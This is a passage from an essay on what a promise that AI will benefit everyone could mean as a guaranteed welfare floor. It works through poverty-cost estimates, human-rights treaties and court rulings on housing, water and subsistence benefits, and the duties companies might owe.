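With a at $3.00 and k at one half, the floor in the table would be $5 today and $50 after a tenfold rise for everyone, but it could never fall below $3.00. This rule seems to suit a promise about AI better than either part alone, because nobody knows whether AI will bring a boom or a crash. But the floor would stay at $5 if only the richest tenth gained.

### The cost of ending extreme poverty

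Raising everyone to the old extreme poverty line of $2.15 a day would have cost about 0.08 per cent of world output in 2023, if each poor person had received exactly the amount they lacked. Someone living on $1.50 a day, for example, would have received 65 cents a day. But nobody knows how much each person consumes, because the surveys behind such figures reach at most one person in ten thousand.

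*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost for a government that lacks this knowledge. Using surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, it found that cash payments could cut the extreme-poverty rate there from 12 to 1 per cent for $170 billion a year. Paul Niehaus, one of the economists who wrote the paper, co-founded GiveDirectly, a charity that makes such payments. The September 2026 version covers 34 countries with 76 per cent of the world's extreme poor.

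The method works as follows. A survey records what each household consumes, along with things an official could verify, such as the size of the family, the material of the house and the appliances in it. The researchers left out income, which is hard to verify, and ethnicity, which would be politically sensitive. They randomly put 60 per cent of each survey into a training set, from which an algorithm learns how much to pay a household with given characteristics. Write z(i) for person i's characteristics and T(z(i)) for the payment. For a fixed budget, the algorithm chooses T to make the average of

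max(0, t − x(i) − T(z(i)))

as small as possible. This is the shortfall that remains after the payment, and it counts as zero for anyone who reaches the threshold. The researchers then applied the learned rule to the other 40 per cent of households and checked how many were still poor.

In the 34 countries, cutting the poverty rate from 13 to 1 per cent would cost $211 billion a year. That is four times what it would cost with perfect knowledge of people's needs, because some money goes to people who do not need it and others get more than they need. It is 19 per cent of the cost of a basic income that pays everyone in those countries the full $2.15 a day. Extending the result to the whole world gives $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world output. Simpler rules would raise the cost, by 39 per cent if every recipient in a country gets the same amount and by 45 per cent if officials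 choose recipients only by where they live.

Levitt (2026), in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, contrasts the earlier version's worldwide figure of $318 billion with $895 billion for a basic income at the poverty line. The two amounts are not comparable, because the $895 billion must cover only the 23 countries for which Sahoo and colleagues give a figure of $170 billion, which is 19 per cent of $895 billion. A worldwide basic income would cost more.

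These estimates use the old poverty line of $2.15 a day. The new line of $3.00 raises the cost by 64 per cent. If that increase held worldwide, the cost would be about $500 billion every year, or 0.46 per cent of world output. The surveys also tend to miss refugees and displaced people, and paying them all the full $2.15 would add at most 0.04 per cent of output. The estimates assume that the payments are additional to existing aid, but they leave out any boost to local economies, which studies of cash transfers have found to be substantial.

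For a floor, the most important limitation is the 1 per cent target, which would leave about 83 million people worldwide below the poverty line. Costs rise faster and faster as the poverty rate approaches zero, because the last poor households look like non-poor ones in the data. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, ending extreme poverty entirely would take something close to a basic income, costing about $1.1 trillion a year in the 34 countries instead of $211 billion. A true guarantee at this level would therefore cost around five times the usual headline figure, unless people whom the formula misses have a reliable way to claim.

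The researchers also tested a version of the arbitrariness objection. They accept that any poverty line is "inherently arbitrary" and that their method places no value on gains just above it. So they compared their method with payments designed to raise living standards generally, with extra weight on the poor and no line. Their method raised their measure of living standards by only 1 per cent less. When the line is very low, then, its exact position makes little difference to who should get the money.

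Economic growth caused most of the past fall in extreme poverty, but it is unlikely to make a guaranteed minimum unnecessary by 2030. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The bank now expects more people to be below the line in 2030 than today unless growth per person picks up. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (Fabre, 2024) calculates that even growth of 7 per cent a year from 2022 would leave 3 per cent of humanity in extreme poverty in 2030 if inequality stayed the same.

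### The cost of higher floors

The World Bank's figures allow a rough estimate of how costs rise with the level of the floor, again assuming perfect knowledge of who is poor. If 811 million people are 9.8 per cent of the world's population, the total is about 8.3 billion people, who consume about $183 billion a day at $22 each.

- **$3.00 a day.** The people below this line have $1.95 on average, so they need another $1.05 each. The total is about $0.85 billion a day, just under half of one per cent of world consumption.
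- **$8.30 a day.** The same 811 million people need $6.35 each. The other 2.9 billion below this line already have at least $3.00, so they need at most $5.30 each. Together that is at most $20.5 billion a day, or about 11 per cent of world consumption.
- **$28 a day.** This is more than the average of $22. Even if all of humanity shared its consumption exactly equally, everyone would fall short, and total consumption would have to grow by more than a quarter.

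Real programmes would cost more, for the reasons that Sahoo and colleagues give, but the relative costs are still informative. Transfers could achieve the lowest floor at a barely noticeable cost, and the $8.30 floor at a serious but imaginable one. Somewhere between $8.30 and $28, redistribution stops being enough and keeping the promise depends on growth. A developer that promises only to end extreme poverty can't plausibly say that the world has to wait for advanced AI to do it.

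### Forty thousand dollars for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues wanted to show that generosity becomes easier in a very rich world. They supposed that the economy had grown until 5 per cent of it could pay for the $40,000 income. If N is the number of people, F the yearly payment and s the share of output, world output has to be

Y = N × F / s.

With the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the payments come to $304 trillion a year, a thousand times the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. For this to be 5 per cent of world output, output must be about $6,000 trillion. The world economy in 2017 was worth $81 trillion at market exchange rates and $128 trillion after adjusting for purchasing power, so it would have to grow 50 to 75 times. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as "just six doublings". Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that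 pace six doublings would take about 210 years.

Paying $40,000 to each of 8.3 billion people would now take $332 trillion, and the required output would be $6.64 quadrillion. World output was $107 trillion in 2023, and growth of about 2.7 per cent a year would bring it to roughly $116 trillion in 2026, in 2023 prices. The economy would have to grow to about 57 times that size, still close to six doublings. Growth since 2017 has brought the target only slightly nearer, because there are more people to pay. These figures also understate the growth needed, because $40,000 buys less than it did in 2017. Keeping its 2017 value in the United States would raise the payment by about a quarter and the multiple to about 71.

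The time needed depends almost entirely on the growth rate. These figures use the multiple of 57 and a constant population.

| Growth of the world economy per year | Years until $40,000 each costs 5% of output |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 164 |
| 7% | about 60 |
| 30% | about 15 |
| 100% | about 6 |

The first row is the World Bank's forecast for 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026). The last row is the slower of two growth rates that Bostrom and colleagues take from the economist Robin Hanson. He expects output to double every year, or even every month, once machines can do everything a human mind can. This year's weak forecast is little evidence against him, because the bank attributes it to energy prices, inflation and borrowing costs during the conflict in the Middle East. O'Neill and colleagues found that predictions of AI's effect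 on world output range from almost nothing to explosive growth, with some in between at a few per cent over a decade. They attribute the disagreement mainly to whether forecasters expect AGI, and note that the low estimates are based only on what models like GPT-4 could do. This seriously weakens those estimates, because models have improved greatly since GPT-4.

Fast growth in output would not be enough, though. The extra output has to include what people on the floor need to buy, and AI may make software and medical research cheap long before it makes housing in a crowded city cheap. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, and argue that economies should aim at "enough for all within planetary boundaries" instead of endless growth. This concern applies much more to high floors than to low ones. The World Bank estimates that the growth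 needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5 per cent to global emissions.

Raising the share s from 5 to 20 per cent also cuts the growth required from 57 times to about 14 times, which removes two of the six doublings. Bostrom and colleagues consider a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. They argue that the exact percentage hardly matters for such a state, as long as it is not zero.

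But even 5 per cent of today's world output would come to $5.8 trillion a year, or about $700 per person worldwide. The total is five times the cost of a basic income at the old extreme-poverty line in the 34 countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied.

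## Human-rights treaties as a source of the floor

A developer that promised a floor could base it on existing human-rights documents. Since 1948, governments have adopted documents that recognise every person's right to food, housing, health care and schooling, and two of them include a right to share in the benefits of science. If these documents also set a minimum level for each right, a company could adopt it, and nobody could accuse the company of picking the cheapest figure.

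### What the instruments contain

The best known of these documents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Article 3 covers physical security, as part of everyone's right to life, liberty and security of person. Article 22 adds social security and the economic, social and cultural rights that a person's dignity requires, in line with each state's resources.

Article 25 comes closest to a welfare floor. It gives everyone the right to a standard of living "adequate for the health and well-being" of themselves and their family, including food, clothing, housing, medical care and social services. It also gives them a right to security in unemployment, sickness, disability, old age and other losses of livelihood beyond their control. The right therefore covers what people would have after losing a job as well as what they have today. The servant fed at her employer's discretion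 lacks that security. Article 25 does not specify how much is "adequate", however. Utrecht University's *Article 25* asks whether the standard includes a computer or guitar lessons, and how much money a person needs each month.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not a treaty. The General Assembly proclaimed it as a "common standard of achievement" for every country. States turned most of it into binding law with two treaties in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture, which member states must respect and ensure immediately. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights ("the Covenant") includes rights to work, social security, health, education and an adequate standard of living. Its first article also sets a minimum for whole peoples by forbidding anyone to deprive a people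 of "its own means of subsistence".

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, used the word "floor" itself in its 2012 Social Protection Floors Recommendation. The recommendation calls on every country to guarantee essential health care, including maternity care, and a basic income for children, older people, and working-age adults who cannot earn enough. Each country sets the income level itself and may base it on the price of necessary goods, the national poverty line or the threshold for social assistance. It should review the level regularly through a transparent procedure.

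The guarantees should reach at least all residents and children. Countries should also extend higher levels of protection "to as many people as possible". The phrase is clearer here than in the AI pledges because it applies only to protection beyond the minimum. The recommendation has two weaknesses as a floor. It lets countries define who counts as a resident, which may exclude some migrants, and it is not binding.

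### Progressive realisation and the minimum core

Most poor countries could not deliver everything in the Covenant at once. Article 2(1) therefore commits each state to taking steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards "achieving progressively" the full realisation of the rights, which lawyers call progressive realisation. Under this standard on its own, a government that has done very little can always claim to be making progress.

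The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and publishes general comments on how it interprets the text. In *General comment No. 3* (1990), it accepted that fully realising the Covenant's rights takes time but held that some duties apply immediately. A state must not discriminate, must begin taking deliberate, concrete steps soon after joining, and must have very good reasons for any deliberate step backwards.

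The committee then added a minimum core, an obligation to secure "minimum essential levels of each of the rights". It argued that without this core, the Covenant would largely lose its reason for existing. The table compares the Covenant's full rights with the committee's examples of core needs.

| Area | Full right | Minimum core |
|---|---|---|
| Food | adequate food and freedom from hunger | essential foodstuffs |
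| Health | the highest attainable standard of health | essential primary health care |
| Housing | adequate housing | basic shelter and housing |
| Education | free primary schooling, with later stages gradually becoming free | the most basic forms of education |

The Covenant therefore has two levels. For each right r, write m(r) for the core level, f(r) for full realisation, and x(i, r) for what person i has. The core is a floor with a separate minimum for every right:

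for every person i and every right r, x(i, r) ≥ m(r).

Because the committee wrote "each of the rights", a state cannot make up for hunger by building more schools. Progressive realisation is the further duty to raise everyone from the minimum level m(r) towards full realisation f(r) as resources allow. A state must fund the core first, but it still has obligations after reaching it, whereas a pure floor promise would require nothing more.

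### When a state cannot afford the core

The committee presumes that a state has failed to meet the core if "any significant number of individuals" lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education. The state can answer that it lacks resources, but only by showing that it has made every effort to use all its available resources and has given the core priority. Even then, it must secure the widest possible enjoyment of the rights, monitor who is going without, and protect vulnerable people through relatively low-cost targeted programmes.

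Suppose the core costs 30 units in each of two countries. One government has 100 units and spends 20 on the core and 15 on a new parliament building. It is in breach because it could have paid for the full core. The other government has 20 units and spends all of them on the core. It has a good defence for now, although the same share of its people may be hungry.

The poorer government must also seek the missing 10 units abroad. The committee reads "available resources" to include what a state can get through international assistance. It holds that all states, particularly those able to help, must cooperate for development, but it did not say how much any of them owes. Even without a new treaty, if AI makes a country much richer, its available resources grow and its defence for leaving people below the core weakens.

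Experts have disagreed about whether lack of money should excuse a state from meeting its minimum obligations. The Limburg Principles, drawn up by a group of experts in 1986, require states to respect minimum subsistence rights for everyone, however poor the country. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights allowed lack of money as a defence in 1990, but its 2000 comment on health held that a state cannot justify failing its core obligations under any circumstances. By 2020 it was again accepting a state's proof that it had made "every reasonable effort". Allowing the defence is realistic, because some states can't meet the stricter standard, but it makes the core obligations a very high priority and not quite a guarantee.

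The words "any significant number" also seem to leave some people unprotected. In a country of 50 million people, 1,000 who lack shelter might not be significant, but a promise to everyone fails if one person is left out. The best reply is that every individual still has the right, and the committee uses the number only to decide when to presume that the state has failed. But the 1,000 might find it harder to get the committee's attention.

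### The right to share in the benefits of science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the closest legal forerunner of a promise that AI will benefit everyone. It gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The drafters dropped "benefits" from an early version, and the French delegate René Cassin was among those who wanted it back. He argued that people who could not contribute equally to science should still be able to share in what it produced. The article does not specify what science should be for. The drafters twice rejected Soviet proposals to do so, partly because they feared that governments would use such wording against scientists.

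Article 15 of the Covenant gave binding force to everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. States mostly neglected this right for decades. The committee interpreted it in *General comment No. 25* (2020), which covers AI among other technologies.

The committee gives "benefits" three meanings: material results such as vaccines, fertilisers and instruments; scientific knowledge itself; and the role of science in forming critical citizens who can take part in a democracy. These meanings are more definite than the pledges, and they differ from the ordinary sense of making somebody better off. A woman who got an excellent AI medical service but lost her job to another AI system would have received a benefit of science, even if her life had become worse overall. Her lost job would raise questions under the Covenant's articles on work and social security.

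The right includes taking part in science as well as receiving its products. The committee considers that everyone may participate in decisions about the direction of science, and that the public should be able to scrutinise some decisions about adopting new techniques. A company that shared AI's benefits perfectly but gave outsiders no influence over what it built would satisfy only part of the right.

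The committee lists twelve core obligations. The most important one for a floor is to ensure access to applications of science that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health" and other economic and social rights. Under this test, the minimum depends on what people need a technology for. In a district with no radiologist, an AI system that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays would probably qualify, while an image generator would not. The minimum can also grow. If people could apply for benefits or see a doctor only through an AI assistant, access to one would become critical.

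Other parts of the comment go well beyond a minimum. States should ensure that everyone has "equal access to the applications of science", particularly those that other rights depend on. Within their resources, states must also make available the best applications people need to reach the highest attainable standard of health. These duties are closer to OpenAI's abandoned phrase "widely and evenly distributed" than to a floor. A developer that adopted only the core obligation would be adopting the least demanding part of the right.

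Ownership is an obstacle to both equal access and a floor. The committee accepts that patents encourage research, but notes that they can make essential medicines too expensive for poor people and draw money away from diseases that offer little profit. Governments can respond by funding neglected research or by rewarding successful discoveries with payments that don't depend on sales. They can also issue compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. At a 2023 forum, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went further and called for a dramatic overhaul of patent and trade rules, according to a UN Human Rights Council report.

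These remedies would work less well for AI. A patent has to describe the invention, so a competitor with a licence can usually copy it. The leading AI companies mostly keep their best models secret, and permission to copy a model is little use without access to it. A competitor who obtained one would still need the hardware to run it.

The comment also calls on states to share the benefits of science with the international community, particularly developing countries and people in poverty, "with due incentives and regulations". This wording could justify policies ranging from modest aid to a large transfer of technology.

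### What UN bodies said about AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 the committee expected AI to greatly increase productivity, but warned that it could also cause unemployment and reinforce discrimination. The committee wanted governments to retrain people who lose their jobs and to regulate the ownership and control of data, and it promised to monitor the new technologies constantly.

The committee has moved slowly since then. In *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights on AI*, Surasky (2025) criticised it for leaving AI out of General comment No. 27, on the environment and sustainable development, adopted in November 2025. In February 2026, the committee held "an initial reflection on artificial intelligence" (UN Geneva, 2026). Surasky's word "unforgivable" is too strong, because the committee had already discussed AI in 2020, but an initial reflection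 six years later falls short of constant monitoring.

Alexandra Xanthaki, the special rapporteur on cultural rights, has come closer than any other UN expert to discussing the developers' promises. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), she wrote that large technology corporations had "hijacked" most creative AI tools and were mainly interested in profit, not the advancement of humanity. She thinks AI can improve everyone's life only if people assess it critically and direct it towards human rights, and that international law is currently too weak to deal with its effects on culture.

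Her report is mainly about protecting creators. She cites an estimate that AI-generated music could put 24 per cent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028, and recommends sharing benefits with people whose work the companies have used. This would compensate contributors, whereas Article 15 gives everyone a share, including people who have contributed nothing. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, in their *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), complained that the debate on AI and cultural rights is too narrow, with authors' interests as one of its two main concerns. They were responding to a UN study that also covers the right to development. Experts discussed a draft of the study in New York in April 2026, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights and the Right to Development*.

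In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on what states must do about AI. CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, describes the report as mostly about due diligence, the process of finding, preventing and answering for risks to human rights. States should, for example, require impact assessments and independent audits, and allow people to contest decisions made with AI. A second summary, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, lists welfare administration among the areas where governments should refrain from using AI if they can't control the risks. A faulty welfare system could cut off the payments that keep somebody above the floor.

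UN bodies have paid much more attention to AI's harms than to the share of its benefits that each person can claim. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, is impatient for progress even on the harms. Third World Network quotes him as asking where the action is, when almost everybody agrees that AI needs governing.

### Grootboom: a right to housing without a number

Since the UN has not set a level, courts are another place to look for one. South Africa's constitution is a good test because it borrows the Covenant's approach. It gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise that right progressively.

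Irene Grootboom was one of 900 people, 510 of them children, who left a crowded shack settlement near Cape Town where a quarter of households had no income. They moved onto vacant private land that the authorities had set aside for low-cost housing. In May 1999 officials evicted them, and workers bulldozed and burned their homes. The group sheltered under plastic sheets on a sports field as the winter rains began.

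In 2000 South Africa's Constitutional Court heard an argument that the state owed a group of homeless people at least the minimum core described in General comment No. 3 of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The court declined to define a minimum core. It reasoned that the committee had developed the idea over years of examining state reports, while the court had no comparable information. Needs also differed, since some people required land, others a house and others money. The court instead asked whether the government's housing programme was reasonable.

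The programme failed this test because, although it was building many permanent houses, it had nothing for people in desperate need who could not wait years for one. The court held that a government cannot defend itself just by showing a statistical improvement if its programme leaves out the people whose needs are most urgent. For the same reason, the floor formula does not use averages.

The judges declared that the state had to provide relief for people with no land and no roof, but they set no deadline and no size or standard for a shelter. The judgment changed national policy and probably helped many people, and the government later created an emergency housing programme. But the judgment did not give Grootboom an enforceable claim to a house, and she was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

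### Mazibuko: how much free water

A minimum should be easier to set for water than for housing, because people can measure water in litres. The Mazibuko case began in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, where residents had paid a flat rate for unlimited water. Johannesburg installed prepaid meters that supplied each property with 6,000 free litres a month and then stopped until somebody bought credit. Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents went to court to ask for 50 litres per person per day.

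The city based its figure on eight people per property, which gives each person 25 litres a day, the minimum in national regulations. Three courts considered the case. The monthly amounts in this table are for eight people over 30 days.

| Decision | Litres per person per day | Free litres per month |
|---|---|---|
| City policy | 25 | 6,000 |
| High Court, 2008 | 50 | 12,000 |
| Supreme Court of Appeal, 2009 | 42 | 10,080 |
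| Constitutional Court, 2009 | no figure | 6,000 left in place |

The Constitutional Court overturned both earlier rulings. It held that the government should normally decide what a social right requires, because it can investigate needs and is accountable to voters. The court added that a fixed quantity might become a rigid standard that ignored people's circumstances. It found the city's policy reasonable, partly because the city had kept revising it during the case and had increased the free supply for households registered as poor.

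The court was right that 25, 42 and 50 litres are all defensible, since experts disagreed and a household with a flush toilet needs more water than one without. But this is the arbitrariness objection to thresholds again, and it does not show that there should be no figure. The city was already using one. The judgment meant that residents had to challenge the reasonableness of a whole policy, which is much harder than showing that somebody has too little water.

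A more serious fault in the city's method was that it set the minimum for each property rather than each person. With 6,000 litres a month, four people on a property get 50 litres each per day, eight get 25 and twenty get 10. The poorest families often share the most crowded properties, so this method can leave out the people who most need the minimum. An AI developer could repeat this mistake by promising access for each household, school or country when its pledge refers to every person.

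### Germany: the legislature has to show its arithmetic

Germany's Constitutional Court has also refused to choose a figure, but its rulings put more pressure on those who do. In 2010 it examined a claim by three families that benefit rates for people without work or other means were too low. The rate at issue for a single adult was 345 euros a month, plus housing costs.

The judges held that human dignity and the constitutional principle that Germany is a social state together guarantee everyone in need a subsistence minimum. This minimum covers physical existence and at least some participation in social, cultural and political life. The legislature sets the amount, but the court intervenes if it is evidently too low or if the legislature did not calculate it by a transparent and sound method from reliable figures.

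The court found that 345 euros was not evidently too low by this standard, but that the way officials had calculated it was unconstitutional. They had started with what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, excluding those on social assistance, and then made deductions. Some deductions were for luxuries such as furs and gliders, although nobody had checked whether these households bought any. Officials had also left out all spending on education. A child under 14 received 207 euros only because that was 60 per cent of the adult rate. The court objected that children are not small adults, and that nobody had investigated what they need for school.

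The court gave the legislature until the end of the year to recalculate the benefits. The adult rate, which had meanwhile risen to 359 euros, went up by only five euros to 364. But the ruling made the figure easier to challenge, because officials now had to publish and defend each step of the calculation. A developer could follow the same rule by publishing how it arrived at its floor, even though it has no electorate to approve the result.

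A second German ruling, in 2019, dealt with whether the state may leave someone with less than the minimum. A job centre had offered a man warehouse work, and he replied that he wanted to work in sales. The job centre cut his benefit of 391 euros by 30 per cent, and raised the cut to 60 per cent after he failed to take up a trial placement. Further refusals could have ended the benefit entirely, and each penalty lasted three months whatever he did.

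| Cut | Euros lost per month | Euros left per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 391.00 |
| 30% | 117.30 | 273.70 |
| 60% | 234.60 | 156.40 |
| 100% | 391.00 | 0 |

The court held that people do not lose their dignity through bad behaviour. The state may still require them to help end their own need, and may cut their benefits by up to 30 per cent if they don't, as long as it makes exceptions for hardship and restores the money once they cooperate. The judges struck down larger cuts because the government had no good evidence that they worked. But they left open the possibility of withdrawing benefits completely when someone wilfully refuses a real and reasonable job that would support them, because that person could end their need at once.

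This compromise is hard to reconcile with a guaranteed minimum. If a dignified life costs 391 euros, a person with 273.70 does not have enough for one. The court also refused to divide the minimum into a protected physical part and a less protected social part, so it cannot argue that the cut affects only extras. It argues instead that the guarantee is for people who cannot support themselves, and that the state may set conditions designed to make them self-supporting. Nickel's view that people should not have to earn a secure claim by good behaviour would rule out even the 30 per cent cut. A developer would face the same question if it wanted to suspend a user who had broken its rules but relied on its system to get work or medical advice.

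### Acceptance and enforcement

Treaties give a developer a list of what a floor should contain, with far more authority than a list the company wrote itself. The Covenant has 173 member states, and its committee has spent decades interpreting it. But neither the text nor the committee specifies an amount of money, water or computing power, and the three court cases suggest that judges will not help much in setting one. The existing figures come mostly from national governments and differ from country to country.

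Acceptance is also incomplete among the countries that matter most for AI. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and the owner of Google DeepMind, signed the economic Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, though it ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. China has ratified the economic Covenant but only signed the civil one. Both treaties bind states, so whether companies have duties of their own is a separate question.

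Enforcement is weak even against states that have ratified the treaty. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reviews their reports and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine a government or order it to pay anyone. Since 2013 individuals have been able to complain to the committee after trying their national courts, but only against the roughly thirty states that have accepted this procedure. Complaints can also take years. The committee's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2026) deals with six complaints from 2022 and 2023.

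The UN's shortage of money has made matters worse. Its treaty bodies lost over 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025, according to UN Geneva's account of a February committee meeting (UN Geneva, 2026). They reviewed fewer states, their backlogs grew, and fewer governments submitted reports. A developer that tied its promise to the Covenant would therefore need its own way to find out who had fallen below the floor.

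### Moyn's charge that human rights are not enough

In *Not Enough* (2018), the historian and legal scholar Samuel Moyn criticizes the human rights movement for seeking a minimum for the poor while saying little about the wealth of the rich. In his account, the welfare states of the 1940s pursued both a guaranteed minimum and greater equality, at least for their own citizens. From the 1970s, human rights became the world's leading moral language, while governments gave up much of their earlier commitment to redistribution. Moyn argues that human rights did nothing to stop the rise in inequality, but he does not claim that they caused it.

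Moyn illustrates this with an imaginary man, Croesus, who owns everything. Croesus dislikes seeing people suffer, so he pays for everyone else to have a decent life and respects all their rights. Moyn argues that nobody in this world would have grounds for complaint based on human rights, although the inequality could hardly be greater. Outcome B, in which one person has 950 and another has 10, is a less extreme version of the same world.

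Defenders of human rights can answer that human-rights law does address inequality. In *General comment No. 25*, the committee describes equality as "at the core of human rights". It warns that rich households get better scientific education and the newest technology, which makes them more productive and then appears to justify their advantage. It wants states to break this circle by reducing inequality itself. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had already submitted a report on extreme inequality in 2015. At the meeting in February 2026, the committee heard that wealth was increasingly concentrated. Moyn's description therefore no longer fits everything UN experts write. But *General comment No. 25* leaves policies for reducing inequality outside its scope, and nothing in the Covenant limits how much one person may own.

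Another answer is that a government can pay for health care, schools and pensions only by taxing those who have more, so guaranteeing the minimum requires redistribution. The strength of this reply depends on how high the minimum is. Ending extreme poverty would cost Croesus very little of his wealth. Fully realising the Covenant's rights would cost him far more, because they include the highest attainable standard of health and, under Article 11, the "continuous improvement of living conditions". Even so, living conditions could improve for everyone while the gap more than doubled, as would happen if everyone else's level rose from 10 to 12 and his rose from 950 to 2,000.

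The most convincing reply is that human rights were never meant to be a complete account of justice. A law against torture can be sound without addressing tax rates, and lawyers who support a guaranteed minimum can also campaign for greater equality as voters. Moyn largely agrees. He wants to keep the minimum, and expects political movements, more than human rights lawyers, to win the equality he thinks is missing.

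## Who would provide the floor: company duties and developers' proposals

Human-rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, but the promise that AI will benefit everyone comes from companies. No treaty makes OpenAI or Anthropic answerable when someone in another country has too little to eat. A floor is guaranteed only if someone has a duty to provide it. A company's duty could come from people's rights, its own promise, or the risks it imposes on others. Developers have also made proposals, most of which give governments the main responsibility.

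### Shue's three duties

In *Basic Rights*, Shue argued that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from deprivation by others, and to aid those who go without anyway. The second duty includes designing institutions so that nobody has a strong incentive to break the first. Shue held that rights to security and food both need all three duties, whereas many people had thought that a right to security only requires others to hold back, while a right to food requires expensive help. Security depends on police, courts and help for victims as well as restraint by possible attackers.

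One of his examples is a village where a landowner grows about a quarter of the local black beans and hires six men. An outside firm offers the landowner a secure income if he grows flowers for export, using equipment that needs only two workers. Four men lose their jobs, beans become scarce and expensive, and some children go hungry. Nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract. The village lacks an institution to carry out the second duty by stopping lawful deals that take away people's food. An AI system that takes over most of a town's clerical work could also do similar damage lawfully.

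A developer can perform the first duty alone, by being careful. A floor depends mostly on the other two, because it has to cover even people the developer never harmed, such as a farmer whose crop fails in a drought.

### What companies must already do

In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whose drafting was led by the political scientist John Ruggie. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. Respecting rights means avoiding harm to them, checking for possible harm in advance, and helping to repair harm that occurs. This responsibility extends to harm linked to a company's products or suppliers. The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations, but France and Germany have since passed laws that require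 some large companies to carry out similar checks.

Under these principles, an AI developer should find out whether a hospital's use of its model puts some patients at an unfair disadvantage, or whether the firms that label its training data mistreat their workers. It has no responsibility to feed people its business has never affected. The official commentary adds that companies may choose to do more for human rights, but that this does not offset harm they do elsewhere, so a developer could not excuse a discriminatory product by giving another one away.

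Ruggie deliberately gave companies a small role. He regarded them as specialised economic bodies, not democratic institutions, and thought their responsibilities should not simply copy those of states. This is a good objection to an unelected company designing and running a floor by itself, but a much weaker objection to a company helping to pay for a floor that others run.

The principles therefore cover Shue's first duty and a little of the second. A promise to "ensure" a benefit for every person goes much further because it includes aiding people whose poverty the company did nothing to cause.

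### Whether the promise itself binds

Courts would probably not enforce a mission statement on behalf of the people it mentions. A contract needs definite terms and another party who can hold the company to them, and the pledges have neither. OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But the directors owe no legal duty to the people who would gain from that purpose, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and could act if it abandoned its mission, but they would act for the public and could not win monthly payments for individuals in need.

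A promise can still bind morally. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise wrongs people because it gave them an assurance they had reason to rely on. OpenAI's early donors and staff probably relied on its mission to some extent, so they have a complaint if OpenAI ignores it. A villager who has never heard of OpenAI hasn't relied on its mission. She is more like a child whose neighbour has promised her parents to look after her. Most people would think the neighbour owes something to the child as well as the parents, even if she doesn't know about the promise.

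The promise seems to create some duty, limited by what the company can do. No developer controls the governments, harvests and wars that determine whether eight billion people have enough, so it can owe at most a serious effort and a fair share of the cost. The promise also doesn't meet Tomalty's requirement that a right be claimable until it specifies who gets what, and from whom.

### A share in return for the risk

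Bostrom and colleagues give a reason for sharing AI's gains that does not depend on anybody's promise. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, she bears part of that risk without having agreed to it. The argument has four steps:

1. Building superintelligent AI exposes everyone alive to some risk of catastrophe, whether or not they consent.
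2. People who impose a risk on others should compensate them for it.
3. Nobody could compensate the victims after a catastrophe, because they would be dead.
4. So everyone exposed to the risk should get a share of the benefits if things go well.

Developers can hardly reject the first step. Amodei warned in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind" those from biology. The second step is easier to dispute. Bostrom and colleagues address it only to people who care about fairness, and accept that applying it too strictly could discourage useful innovation, since inventors would pay for the risks they impose on others without being paid for all the benefits.

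Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish a floor. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so compensation in proportion to the risk would give everyone about the same amount. That amount would bring a person up to the threshold only if it were at least as large as their shortfall. If four people have 4, 8, 14 and 20, and the threshold is 10, paying them 3 each costs 12 and leaves the poorest person at 7. Equal payments would have to be 6 each, or 24 in total, to bring everyone up to the threshold, although paying 6 to the first person and 2 to the second would achieve this for 8.

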